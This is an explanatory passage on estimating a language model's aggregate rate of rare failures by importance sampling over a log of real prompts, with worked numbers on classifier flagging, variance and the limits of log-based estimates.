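An evaluator with access to a large log of real prompts can avoid estimating a separate weight. Suppose the log contains M prompts. The evaluator selects prompt i with a known probability πᵢ, making this probability higher for prompts that look dangerous, and runs the model once on each selected prompt. Let fᵢ be 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated aggregate rate is

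(1/M) × Σ fᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers the selected prompts. A failure on a prompt with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 failures. This is importance sampling applied to the traffic, and it's unbiased as long as every prompt that could fail has some chance of selection. The rare category influences the estimate in proportion to its actual share of the log, without anyone having to count it.

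Suppose a log of 100 million prompts from Example A contains 10,000 rare ones, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the others. The evaluator runs the model ten times on each of the roughly 109,000 flagged prompts and averages the results for each prompt. This should produce about 90 failures, enough to estimate the flagged prompts' contribution to within about 11%. This method requires about 1.1 million model runs and a classifier that uses little enough compute to run on the whole log, but nobody has to read a million prompts to find the weight.

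The prompts that the classifier missed, which account for about 10% of all expected failures, are harder to handle. If the evaluator also tests 100,000 unflagged prompts, about one of them will be rare, and it will fail once in a thousand runs. The evaluator would therefore almost always see no failure among them and understate the total by about 10%. Occasionally the evaluator would see one, which would count about 1,000 times and make the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, but a typical result is too low.

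The log must also contain enough rare prompts. A log of 100,000 prompts would contain only about 10, so the estimate would vary by about 32% from one log to the next, the same as the error from counting. A much larger log can have the same problem if a few prompts cause all the failures. If one rare prompt in a thousand always fails and the others never do, the log of 100 million contains only about 10 prompts that fail. The resulting error is again about 32%, and running each prompt more often would not reduce it.

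Importance sampling is harder when the evaluator generates prompts instead of drawing them from a log. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that searching over inputs this way requires their exact probabilities, and that for the rarest targets the search often finds no input that triggers the behavior, so the estimate is zero. Nobody knows the exact probability that a user will type a particular request. A log avoids this problem because every prompt in it counts equally, but it can't represent a category that users haven't sent yet. For that category, the evaluator still needs a separate failure rate and a separate guess at the weight.
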